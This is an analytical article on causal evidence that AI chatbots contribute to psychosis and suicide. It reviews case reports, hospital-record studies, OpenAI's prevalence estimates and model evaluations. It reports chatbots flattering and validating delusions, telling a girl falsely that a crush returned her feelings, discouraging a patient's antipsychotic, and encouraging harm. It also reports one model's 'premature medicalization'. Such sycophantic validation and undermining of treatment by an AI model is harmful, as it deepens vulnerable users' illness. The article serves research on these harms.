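The second step is the hardest because the supposed effect can produce the supposed cause, which is called reverse causation. Augustin (2025), in *KI-assoziierte Psychose*, points out that psychotic symptoms with an independent origin may lead someone to use a chatbot more intensively, in which case the log would record a decline that the chatbot did not start.

A chat log can make it look as if a chatbot caused a psychosis that was already developing. People in the early stages of a first psychotic episode often search online about their delusional perceptions, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, and a chatbot can take the place of a search engine. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, report that anxiety, depression and irritability usually precede the first clear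 psychotic symptoms by two to four weeks. If someone starts talking to a chatbot every night during those weeks, the log will open with ordinary worries and end in delusion, just as it would if the chatbot had caused the illness. Mania makes the cause even harder to judge, because manic people sleep little and talk a lot, and a chatbot is available all night, so heavy use may be a result of the illness.

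Evidence from outside the log can help. If a colleague remembers strange remarks from before the nightly chats began, the illness probably came first. If someone used a chatbot heavily for a year without trouble and deteriorated soon after an update to the model, that would point towards the chatbot, though the timing could be a coincidence.

Even if the illness came first, heavy use of the chatbot may then make it worse, as Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest.

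### Three published cases

The woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother is "Ms. A" in *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), which describes her as a medical professional who understood how language models work. She took venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and methylphenidate, a stimulant. She began using GPT-4o after what she called a "36-hour sleep deficit" on call, and asked it whether her brother, a software engineer, had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". During another sleepless night, she pressed the chatbot to "unlock" information about him and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy".

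In the log, the chatbot warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of his life online, told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and encouraged her with the words "You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital. By this account, the idea of a hidden digital brother was hers, and the chatbot supplied supporting detail and reassurance as her belief grew stronger. Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming the delusions. The log cannot show what the lost sleep and the stimulant would have done to her without a chatbot.

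Nobody could ethically re-expose her to the chatbot to test its effect, and her relapse can't substitute for that test because her medication and sleep also changed. In hospital, doctors had withheld the stimulant, reduced the antidepressant and given her antipsychotics, and the delusions resolved. After her discharge, her psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs, and she went back to ChatGPT. Three months later, after another period of sleep loss, this time on a trip, she again believed that she was in contact with her brother.

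ChatGPT was also now running a different model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and her second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues take this as support for the possibility that the chatbot's role was "more coincidental than causal". It does suggest that she could relapse without a flattering model, but it is weaker evidence about the first episode, because that episode may have left her more vulnerable to a second.

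The first episode scores 2 on the Naranjo scale, with two points for timing and one for the clinicians' direct observation, minus one for rival causes. Counting the relapse as a successful re-exposure would raise the total to 4. Both totals mean that the chatbot is a "possible" cause of the episode, which is also its grade under the WHO-UMC criteria. A grade of "probable" seems fair for the narrower claim that its replies shaped this particular belief, since a stimulant or a sleepless night would not explain how she knew about digital resurrection tools.

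In the second case, the chatbot's replies were worse, but the evidence that the chatbot started the illness is weaker. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. Over the following week, he slept about five hours in six nights and came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected. He talked at length with GPT-4o for what he called "post-psychedelic integration". Routine blood tests were normal. Doctors did not scan his brain because they saw no neurological signs and he had recently taken several drugs.

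The transcript contains some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan, but most of it is very different. "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed," the chatbot told him. When he asked about mania, it replied that manic people usually lose insight, whereas he was "checking in". It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. He told his doctors that he was using technology as a mirror, an image that also appears in the chatbot's replies.

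The transcript starts after he had taken the drugs, so it cannot show how he would have responded to the chatbot without them. He does not ask for such enthusiasm in it, but he may have done so in a separate chat that Shah and Morrin did not have. His recovery is also weak evidence about the chatbot's role, because the ward banned ChatGPT while also giving him olanzapine and sleeping pills and keeping him away from recreational drugs. After recovering, he put the same prompt into a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. This offers a small comparison between the models, but it used a single prompt and took place at a later date.

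Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause, so the claim that the chatbot started the episode should be graded "unlikely". The Naranjo total is 0, or "doubtful", because nobody can tell whether the first symptoms came before or after the first of these chats. The claim that the chatbot made him refuse treatment has more support, since he cited its advice when he declined olanzapine in the emergency department. But he refused olanzapine again weeks later, after his family and doctors had restricted his use of the chatbot, and that refusal also rates only "possible".

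In a contrasting case from the review by Abesadze and colleagues, a 19-year-old's chatbot, which he called Noah, told him that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to stop his antipsychotic. The tablets seemed not to work, but he improved after his doctors switched him to a long-acting injection, which does not depend on a daily decision to take a pill. This suggests that missed doses had been holding back his recovery, although he also received education about his illness and more human company.

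The third patient is a 13-year-old girl. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports that her parents confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages between her and a chatbot, going back three months before she reached hospital. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. By the time she reached hospital, she had spent a week with cold symptoms, total insomnia, fluctuating confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had a low fever and a fast heartbeat, held grandiose delusions, and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians.

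Doctors admitted her to a children's ward for extensive physical investigations, which found no underlying physical pathology. Aquilina still thinks the patient, who had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks, probably had a viral illness. This is compatible with the doctors' finding because a mild infection need not have caused the psychosis. But fever and confusion alongside new psychosis raise the possibility of brain inflammation, and Aquilina does not list the tests, so readers cannot judge how firmly the doctors excluded it.

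Three months of messages is longer than the two to four weeks of early symptoms that Tong and colleagues describe, so reverse causation is a less complete explanation here. But the girl already had a history of anxiety, low mood and suicidal thoughts, and mood disorders ran in her family. Two months after her first hospital visit she had a depressive episode, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. With that diagnosis, she might well have had a manic episode eventually. Even so, she might not have had one at 13, and if the messages brought her illness forward by years, that is a real effect.

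It is unclear whether lost sleep should count as a rival cause. The girl later recalled staying up for five hours at night talking to the chatbot, "like a replacement friend". If those nights helped to bring on the mania, the lost sleep was a mediator, a step between the chatbot and the illness, and counting it as a rival would understate the chatbot's part. If the mania was already keeping her awake, the lost sleep was a symptom. Timestamps could help to separate the two, but Aquilina does not give any, and does not identify the chatbot or its version. The Naranjo score is again 2, and "possible" is the right grade.

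Several such cases together can justify more concern than any one of them. UMC's *Clinical assessment* explains that a safety signal typically needs more than one report, and that UMC judges a series of reports by Austin Bradford Hill's 1965 criteria for causation. The series has to be sound, though. Abesadze and colleagues use 35 publications, including opinion articles and a survey of 1,004 students, but describe them as 35 clinical cases. One entry they label a clinical report is a case that Augustin took from the *Wall Street Journal*.

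### Four roles for the chatbot

Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and the psychiatrist John Torous wanted something more precise than one label for all these cases. *Beyond artificial intelligence psychosis*, their 2026 paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*, distinguishes four roles, each of which implies a different causal claim. *Characterizing the spiral* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* both summarise these roles.

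| Role | What happens | What it implies about cause |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | New symptoms emerge after intense use | Without the chatbot, no episode, or a later one |
| Amplifier | The chatbot reinforces existing or early symptoms | Without it, a milder or shorter illness |
| Coauthor | User and chatbot develop a harmful story over many exchanges | Without it, different beliefs and perhaps different actions |
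| Object | The delusion is about the chatbot | Nothing, taken alone |

Being the object of a delusion implies little about whether an AI model caused harm, because delusions have always drawn on the technology of their time. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026) mentions James Tilly Matthews, whose delusions, recorded in 1810, involved a mechanical "air loom" that influenced him. Similarly, a patient who believes that ChatGPT is spying on him may never have opened it. A model that coauthors a delusion can make it more dangerous by shaping its content, even without making it more severe, because content affects what people do. For example, a delusion that a relative is a poisoner is more dangerous than one about enlightenment.

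A chatbot can play several roles in one case. GPT-4o was a coauthor of Ms. A's first delusions and possibly their catalyst. In her second episode, she believed that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone, which made it an object of her delusions. For the man who had taken drugs, the chatbot was an amplifier and a coauthor. Whether it was a catalyst or an amplifier for the 13-year-old depends on whether her earlier low mood was already the start of bipolar disorder.

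"Catalyst" is the hardest role to assign because it assumes the counterfactual that the investigator is trying to establish. A clinician who finds heavy chatbot use followed by psychosis, with no earlier illness in the notes, may choose it even if earlier symptoms went unrecorded. Pierre and colleagues give the same warning about press reports that describe people as previously well. The problem also affects larger studies such as *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), which looked for the chatbot's role in hospital records.

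### The dispute over the name

Nielsen and Osler (May 2026) object to both common labels because "AI psychosis" groups together conditions that may need different treatment, and "AI-induced psychosis" attributes too much of the cause to the technology. They argue that if chatbots could induce psychosis in healthy people, clinics should be seeing far more cases, given how many people use chatbots. They think it more plausible that chatbots aggravate existing problems and that vulnerable people seek out more intense conversations. Similarly, Torous had expected a wave of patients that never came, according to the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026).

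A shortage of cases limits how much harm chatbots can be doing overall. It is weaker evidence that they cause none, because a component cause that needs several unusual conditions alongside it will produce few cases.

The best reply to Nielsen and Osler is that a trigger in a vulnerable person is still a cause. They concede that substance-induced psychosis also seems to involve some predisposition, yet psychiatrists still call it substance-induced. Drug-safety practice follows the same principle. Under the instructions for question 5 of the Naranjo scale, a "risk or susceptibility factor is not an alternative cause". For example, when a drug harms someone whose genes make it dangerous for them, the harm is still a reaction to the drug.

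For Ms. A, this rule could change the grade. If her sleep loss and her stimulant could have caused the episode without the chatbot, question 5 subtracts a point and the total is 2. If they only made her susceptible, and her doctors had excluded everything else, the same question adds two points and the total is 5, which is "probable". The reply settles how to score a vulnerability, but not whether a given factor was a vulnerability or an alternative cause, and sleep loss can be either. It also cannot show that the chatbot triggered anything. Psychiatrists have much better evidence that stimulants can bring on psychosis than that chatbots can.

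Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, thinks that focusing too much on the user lets companies avoid responsibility. Pierre and colleagues had suggested that treating a chatbot as godlike might be a risk factor, and that knowing more about AI might protect people. In *AI literacy is a deflection of responsibility*, Jutla (2026) replies that the way companies design and market these products predictably leads to such reverence, and that Ms. A's understanding of language models had not protected her. But Jutla told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to have been the sole cause of her psychosis.

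It is also unclear whether the condition should have its own diagnosis. Nielsen and Osler compare "AI-induced psychosis" to "job loss psychosis", which they call a caricature. Losing a job can contribute to a breakdown, but psychiatrists do not name the illness after it. In August 2026, Au Yeung and colleagues gave arguments for and against a new diagnosis. It would prompt clinicians to ask about chatbots, give researchers shared criteria and put pressure on developers. They also see something new in a delusion that a chatbot helps to build turn by turn. The arguments against are that the evidence is thin and skewed towards dramatic cases, and that existing diagnoses, such as acute and transient psychotic disorder, may already fit some of the patients. The name could also stigmatise people and draw attention away from other harms, such as worsening eating disorders. They do not choose a side,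 but argue that action on the harms should not wait until the question is settled.

For now they write "AI-associated psychosis", as do Augustin and, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Pierre. Tong and colleagues keep "AI-induced psychosis" but say that they do not mean "induced" causally. This is hard to reconcile with their preference for the term because of its "greater etiological precision", since etiology is the study of causes. "AI-associated" avoids this problem, but it could also include a patient whose only connection with a chatbot is a delusion about one.

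## Estimating how common the harm is, and whether it exceeds chance

Grading single cases cannot show whether chatbots have made suicide or psychosis more common. So many people use chatbots that some of those who die by suicide or develop psychosis will be users by coincidence. An estimate therefore has to start from the base rate, which is how often the harm occurs in a population, whether or not chatbots contribute to it.

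### How many deaths to expect by coincidence

In 2021, the latest year for which the WHO has data, 8.9 people in every 100,000 died by suicide worldwide, according to UN News (2025). ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). With the rate rounded to 9, the calculation is

900,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 81,000 deaths a year

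About 81,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users would therefore die by suicide each year, or more than 1,500 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

This assumes, not quite rightly, that users die at the world's average rate, that the rate has not changed since 2021, and that the number of users stays at 900 million all year. Regional rates run from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa, which would give between 36,000 and 103,500 deaths. IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) points out that the world rate is also age-standardised, meaning that the WHO adjusts it to a standard mix of ages. Few ChatGPT users are small children, which raises the expected number. Distressed people may be more likely than others to use a chatbot, which would raise it further. But the expected number stays in the tens of thousands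 or just above on any of these assumptions.

Very few of these deaths become public cases. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues searched a database of AI incidents the OECD compiles from news reports. After removing duplicates and general stories, they found one individual American case of suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm linked to a chatbot in 2024 and three in 2025. About 18% of ChatGPT's users are in the United States, so even at the world suicide rate, about 14,000 American users would die by suicide in a year if ChatGPT had no effect.

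We would expect a few well-documented deaths among users whether chatbots were harmful, harmless or even mildly protective, so such cases prove little about whether chatbots raise the risk of death. Showing that they do requires evidence of an excess, meaning more deaths among users than the same people would have suffered without chatbots.

A chatbot could cause many extra deaths without a visible change in national statistics. Suppose ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 1%, which would mean about 800 extra deaths a year. The world suicide rate fell by about the same proportion between 2019 and 2021, from 9.0 to 8.9 per 100,000 people, before ChatGPT existed. Ordinary drift of this size would hide 800 extra deaths or 800 lives saved. The lack of a visible rise in suicides is therefore poor evidence that chatbots are safe.

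### What hospital records contain

Bergson and colleagues looked for AI-associated psychosis in the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read the remaining notes. Of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care, they classed 28, or about one in 7,700, as having AI psychosis, which they defined as psychosis that chatbot use had worsened. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used AI for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes.

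Seventeen of the 28 patients with AI psychosis were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 ordinary users and 8 of the 28 who only had delusions about AI. Most of the patients with AI psychosis had been in psychiatric treatment, so these figures don't show that chatbots are making healthy people psychotic. A patient can be treated for depression or anxiety for years before a first psychotic episode. Of the 28, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, 24 had received outpatient treatment and 16 had already been in a psychiatric hospital. At least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients must therefore have had a history of medication, and at least 5 an earlier hospital stay. Bergson and colleagues give no dates for the medication, so some of it may have started with the psychosis, but the hospital stays came before.

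Bergson and colleagues also sorted the 28 cases by the four roles that Flathers and colleagues proposed. They judged the chatbot to be an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18 cases, the object of the delusion in 6 and a catalyst in 3. One case fit no role. They found no cases of the fourth role, coauthor, but they were reading doctors' notes, and that role is hard to identify without a chat log.

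They suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable to a chatbot's influence. The difference could also come from how doctors work. A doctor who meets a patient with new psychosis takes a full history and looks for triggers, but one who has treated someone's schizophrenia for ten years may never ask about chatbots.

In an earlier study, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched psychiatric notes from the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. The notes covered 53,974 patients from September 2022 to June 2025, and the search terms were "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely variants and misspellings. They found 126 patients whose notes mentioned chatbots and judged that 38 had possibly suffered harm. They counted any use that might contribute to symptoms as harm, a much broader definition than Vanderbilt's. Eleven cases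 involved delusions, six involved suicidality or self-harm and five involved eating disorders. They also found 32 patients who seemed to be using chatbots constructively, for example for company or to learn about their illness, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

The three researchers say they don't know what would have happened to these patients without a chatbot, and that their numbers are not an incidence rate. Østergaard went further in Aarhus University's *New research*, saying that "we now know enough" to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. Thirty-eight patients without a comparison group cannot establish that, though it may be sensible advice from a psychiatrist who would rather warn too early than too late. A general warning could also put off patients like the 32 who seemed to benefit.

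### Reports from users and their families

Many people who are harmed never reach a psychiatric clinic. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that a support group, the Human Line Project, collected through a web form between August 2025 and February 2026. Ninety-five came from users. The other 90 came from relatives, partners and friends, and four of those described a death by suicide. Clinicians who read the reports found clear delusions in 102, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs.

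Everyone in the sample had come forward to report harm, so it can't be used to estimate how common harm is, though it does show how much the findings depend on who is reporting.

| Feature of the report | From users (95) | From others (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48% | 62% |
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |
| Suspected first mental illness | 32% | 59% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 55% | 9% |
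| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |

Some of the gaps have a psychological explanation. People with delusions seldom recognise them, so relatives are better placed to report them. Relatives may also be more likely to write in about severe cases. Users have read the chatbot's replies, which relatives may never have seen, and this could explain why users were far more likely to report that the chatbot encouraged harm.

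Other gaps come from the forms. The form for relatives had a direct question about whether the person had become isolated, but none about earlier diagnoses. That omission mostly explains the figure of 9%, and it also makes the relatives' 59% for a first mental illness hard to trust. More than half of the users, who described their own histories, reported an earlier diagnosis. Even the clinicians often disagreed over whether a report described a new illness.

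Eighty-six reports gave a start date for the harm, and most of these dates fell between April and September 2025. GPT-4o's sycophantic update and ChatGPT's broader memory both arrived in April 2025. Morrin and colleagues mention both, but allow that the cluster may only reflect growing use. The cluster may also reflect when the form opened, which was August 2025. People tend to report recent troubles, and the median length of symptoms was four months, so someone who filled in the form that autumn would typically have been describing harm that began in the early summer.

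### OpenAI's estimates and the problem of denominators

OpenAI can look for signs of illness in users' conversations. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, in a given week, about 0.07% of users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. If these shares were the same in February 2026, when ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, they would amount to about 630,000 and 1.35 million people.

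These estimates show how many distressed people use ChatGPT, but not whether it made anyone worse. Any product with this many users would have many suicidal people among them. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* cites indications that, for every adult who dies by suicide, more than 20 others may attempt it. At that ratio, the 81,000 expected deaths would mean more than 1.6 million attempts a year.

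Detection errors can greatly distort estimates of how common a rare problem is. OpenAI says that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. Suppose a detector catches 90% of users in crisis and wrongly flags only one in 1,000 of the rest. If 100 users in a million are in crisis, it flags 90 of them and about 1,000 others. The flagged share is 0.11%, more than ten times the true share of 0.01%. OpenAI does not publish its detector's error rates, and it warns that its estimates "may change materially" as its methods improve.

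Bergson and colleagues' 0.013% and OpenAI's 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages all have different denominators, although Bergson and colleagues write that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's.

| Source | What counts as a case | Out of | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergson and colleagues | Notes describe chatbot use that worsened psychosis | Mental health patients at one US centre | 40 months | 0.013% |
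| The Danish study | Notes suggest any mental harm from a chatbot | Psychiatric patients in one region | 33 months | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Weekly ChatGPT users | One week | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Messages | Not stated | 0.01% |

The Danish share equals OpenAI's share of weekly users only by coincidence. The Danish patients were already in psychiatric care, the period was almost three years, and most of the 38 had problems other than delusions. A share of messages also differs from a share of users, because one very ill person who writes all night can produce hundreds of messages but counts as a single user.

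Converting a weekly share into a yearly one requires knowing how often the same people reappear. If the same users show signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly share is the same as the weekly share, 0.07%. If they are different people each week, it is 3.6%. OpenAI could measure the yearly share by counting each account once over a year.

A hospital knows its patients but not how many of them use chatbots. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German university hospital, cites estimates that about 25% to 50% of people surveyed use such chatbots for their mental health, but notes that figures for patients are mostly missing. Without those figures, nobody can compare the rate of psychosis among patients who use chatbots with the rate among those who don't.

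### Why reports can rise when the risk does not

The number of recorded cases depends heavily on who gets asked. Neither the Vanderbilt nor the Danish patients had routinely been asked about chatbots, so a case entered the records only if someone happened to mention one. *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort* describes a Nigerian clinic where two clinicians added questions about AI to their ordinary interviews. Of 28 patients, 12 reported some stress related to AI, and 3 said that their suicidal thoughts had worsened after a distressing exchange with a chatbot. All three had felt rejected or dismissed by the chatbot, which is nearly the reverse of sycophancy. The sample is tiny, but a rate of 3 in 28 suggests that ordinary notes might miss many cases.

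Awareness also changes over time. Østergaard told NR Times that part of the rise in the Danish records probably came from staff paying more attention to chatbots, though he feared the problem was more common than people thought. The Vanderbilt study began because clinicians there had noticed more patients with delusions about AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). A hospital that looks for cases because it has noticed a cluster is likely to find more than a hospital chosen at random.

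Mengesha and colleagues point out that press coverage adds a bias towards dramatic events reported in English and away from slow or private harms. It can also distort a count. When they used a language model to count the relevant harms in another database, the AI Incident Database, the total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. There were few individual cases, and almost all of the increase came from two entries, one about OpenAI's statement on its own users and the other about chatbot personas that appeared to promote harm.

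Growth in use can produce a rise in cases by itself. Of Vanderbilt's 28 cases, 24 entered the records after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues connect this with the model's sycophancy, though they say that their study cannot establish causation. The period after the release covers 57% of the study's months, so if use had been constant, about 16 cases would be expected in it. But Mengesha and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at 140 million in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. If cases followed the number of users, and use in 2023 was somewhere between a steady climb from zero and a constant 140 million, about 23 to 25 of the 28 would fall after the release. The actual 24 is within that range, which leaves little of the rise to attribute to GPT-4o. This check is rough, since it applies worldwide figures to one American hospital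 and only 15 of the 28 patients were recorded as using ChatGPT.

Mengesha and colleagues try to separate growth in the number of conversations about suicide and self-harm from the risk that each one is harmful. They define exposure as the number of such conversations between American users and chatbots, and harm as the number in which the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. They estimate that exposure tripled between 2024 and 2025, from about 4 million conversations to 12 million, while harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share of conversations that were harmful therefore fell by nearly half.

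The trend is more believable than the totals. The estimate assumes that OpenAI's 0.15% applied to every chatbot throughout both years. It also takes the share of bad replies from OpenAI's tests, which use conversations chosen because they are likely to go wrong. OpenAI warns that these error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, so 4 million is probably far too high. Mengesha and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that both rose. The rest of the probability falls on outcomes with no clear classification.

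### Comparing periods before and after a change

An interrupted time series is the most direct way to test whether a new model caused an excess. Researchers record an outcome every day or week, fit the trend before the change, and check whether the outcome departs from that trend afterwards. In its simplest form, the model is

outcome on day *t* = starting level + trend × *t* + jump + change in trend × days since the change

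where the last two terms apply only after the change. The jump captures an immediate effect and the change in trend captures one that grows or fades. A second series that the change could not have affected helps to rule out other events.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used this design to study 19 changes to companion apps and general chatbots, such as shutdowns, new restrictions and the removal of features. The researchers collected about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit communities devoted to the products, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They used software to classify the language, and three unrelated communities (on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa) served as controls. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10% after a change, and the odds for suicidal language rose by 11.5%, though the second estimate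 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. The rise in suicidal language was larger when a change removed something that users relied on for their relationship with the chatbot.

Posts are weak evidence of illness. A product change can bring angry newcomers into a community, and a classifier may misread a user who writes that the company has killed a companion. Do and colleagues also included most kinds of change only if there was evidence of a negative reaction, which made them more likely to find distress. And the study mainly measures what happens when a company takes something away. A rise in distress after a chatbot disappears could mean that it was good for its users or that it made them dependent.

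*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) addresses the question about GPT-4o more directly. They tracked 137,154 posts in Reddit's main ChatGPT community over three years and found that posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, and about emotional attachment to it, began to rise almost immediately after GPT-4o's release. Their monitoring method could have detected the growth in emotional engagement by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the issue. They write that GPT-4o appears to have driven much of the rise, but they did not do the fuller analysis needed for a formal causal claim. Their method allowed the trend to change only on the dates of twelve model releases, so if something else had changed people's habits in the spring of 2024, the method would still have placed the change at a release.

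A stronger study would use hospital admissions or deaths. Companies would have to disclose when each version and feature reached each group of users, how many users each region had, and what else changed at the same time. Features released in stages are especially useful. If ChatGPT's broader memory makes psychosis more likely, admissions should have risen first among paying users, who received it almost two months before free users got a lighter version. Health services do not know who pays for ChatGPT, so OpenAI would have to help link the records.

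Even perfect data would not reveal a small effect from a brief change. ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users in late April 2025, by linear interpolation between the figures that Mengesha and colleagues give. About 865 of them would die by suicide in an average week, and chance alone would move that number by up to about 58 in most weeks. The sycophantic update was live for less than a week, so it would have had to raise suicides among users by about 7% to stand out from chance. It would be even harder to link the update to psychosis that takes months to develop.

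### Comparing people with themselves and with others

A self-controlled case series uses only people who came to harm and compares different periods in each person's life. In an invented example, 200 people had a first admission for psychosis during one year, and each had used a chatbot heavily for three months of that year. If heavy use made no difference, a quarter of the admissions, or 50, would fall in those months. If 80 did, there would be about 27 admissions per month of heavy use (80/3) and about 13 per month at other times (120/9), so the risk would be twice as high during heavy use.

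Because each person serves as their own control, genes, childhood and anything else that stays the same cannot distort the comparison. Factors that change over time still can. For example, a user may start taking drugs and talking to a chatbot in the same week, or early psychosis may drive someone to a chatbot. Either could produce the same doubling even if the chatbot had no effect. Researchers can reduce this problem by defining exposure through something the user did not choose, such as an update to the model. Studying suicide requires an adapted version of the method, because death ends the period in which the person can be observed. In every version, the company would have to provide each person's dates and hours of use, and researchers would need permission to link them to medical records.

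A case-control study compares patients with people who stayed well. In another invented example, researchers match 300 patients with new psychosis to 900 controls of the same age, sex and psychiatric history, and find heavy chatbot use in 60 of the patients and 90 of the controls. The odds of heavy use are 60/240 among the patients and 90/810 among the controls, giving an odds ratio of 2.25. For a rare illness this is close to the relative risk, so the formula for the probability of causation would give about 0.56 if there were no confounding.

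Chat logs recorded before anyone fell ill avoid a bias in what families remember. The family of someone who has fallen ill will search that person's phone and their own memories for an explanation, which the family of a healthy control has no reason to do. Logs would also let researchers compare people who used a chatbot equally heavily but received different replies. This would measure the effect of the model's behaviour more directly than comparing hours of use.

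Psychiatrists at UCSF hope to find warning signs in chat logs that companies could use to restrict access or alert parents. Patients' logs alone are not enough to identify useful signs, because a pattern found in every patient's log may be just as common among heavy users who stay well. Companies would therefore have to keep the logs long enough to study, record which model and instructions produced each reply, and ask healthy users to share their logs.

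## Testing the model: the same user, different models

Researchers without the companies' logs can compare models' replies, but not the health of the people who received different ones. In the invented case, a man suspects that his employer is having him followed. If a researcher sends his messages to two models, she may get agreement that the cars outside look suspicious from one and a question about how he has been sleeping from the other. The man, his isolation and his wording are the same both times, so the difference comes from the models.

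A difference between models' responses could also come from chance. A model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same message in several ways. Researchers therefore need repeated runs or many different messages before they can treat a difference as a lasting trait.

### Single messages and scripts

Elaine Shen, Amandeep Jutla and colleagues published a simple version of this test in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026. They sent three versions of ChatGPT 79 statements that a person with psychosis might plausibly make and 79 ordinary ones, according to The Washington Times (2026). Raters judged most replies to the ordinary statements completely appropriate. For every version, they judged more replies to the psychotic statements than to the ordinary ones partly or completely inappropriate, as NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology* reports.

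JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that GPT-5 did better than the free product in a direct comparison, although the three versions had overlapping confidence intervals. The free product is a service rather than a fixed set of weights, so that comparison does not completely isolate the model.

The study's best-known number is easy to misread in the headline of Dolan (2026), *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*. The 26 is a ratio of odds, and it compares replies to psychotic statements with replies to ordinary ones, not the free version with a paid one. If 5% of replies to ordinary statements were inappropriate (an invented figure), odds 26 times as high would mean that 58% of replies to psychotic statements were inappropriate, which is about 12 times the rate.

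A single message cannot show what a model does as a delusion grows. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an early attempt to test this, used scripts in four phases. In turns 4 to 6, the simulated user starts to voice delusional ideas and look for validation. By turns 7 to 9, the user firmly believes them and confides only in the chatbot. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, the models reinforced the delusions to different degrees, and did so more when the user only hinted at them.

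Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, used a script of one message a day for 30 days. In it, a user who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep asks increasingly suspicious questions about technology. Fifteen models received the same messages, and four psychology students rated how far each reply recognised that he might be ill.

Claude Haiku 4.5 first raised the possibility on day 3, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7 and GPT-4o on day 22. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same company's successor to Claude Sonnet 4, raised it on day 6. The user's words were the same for both models, so the user cannot explain the difference.

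The two GPT-5.1 models eventually treated the user as unwell, but neither advised him to step away from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 advised him to do so on 28 of the 30 days, but Sterna and colleagues also class its early alarm as a fault, which they call "premature medicalization".

Each model had only one run, and the scripted user ignores whatever he is told. If a chatbot told a real person on day 3 to see a doctor, he might go and never write the other 27 messages.

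### One test, step by step

The man in a script is an invention. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, used real conversations instead:

1. They started from the chat logs of people who reported psychological harm linked to chatbots, and removed names and other identifying details.
2. They cut out stretches of up to 20 messages in which the original chatbot showed one of 16 behaviours. These include endorsing a delusion, telling users that their ideas have grand significance, declaring romantic feelings and discouraging self-harm. This gave them 589 different stretches from 18 people.
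3. They gave a model the log up to one of the user's messages and recorded its reply. They then discarded the reply and gave the model the log up to the next message, with the original chatbot's answers still in place. Every model therefore faced exactly the same conversation.
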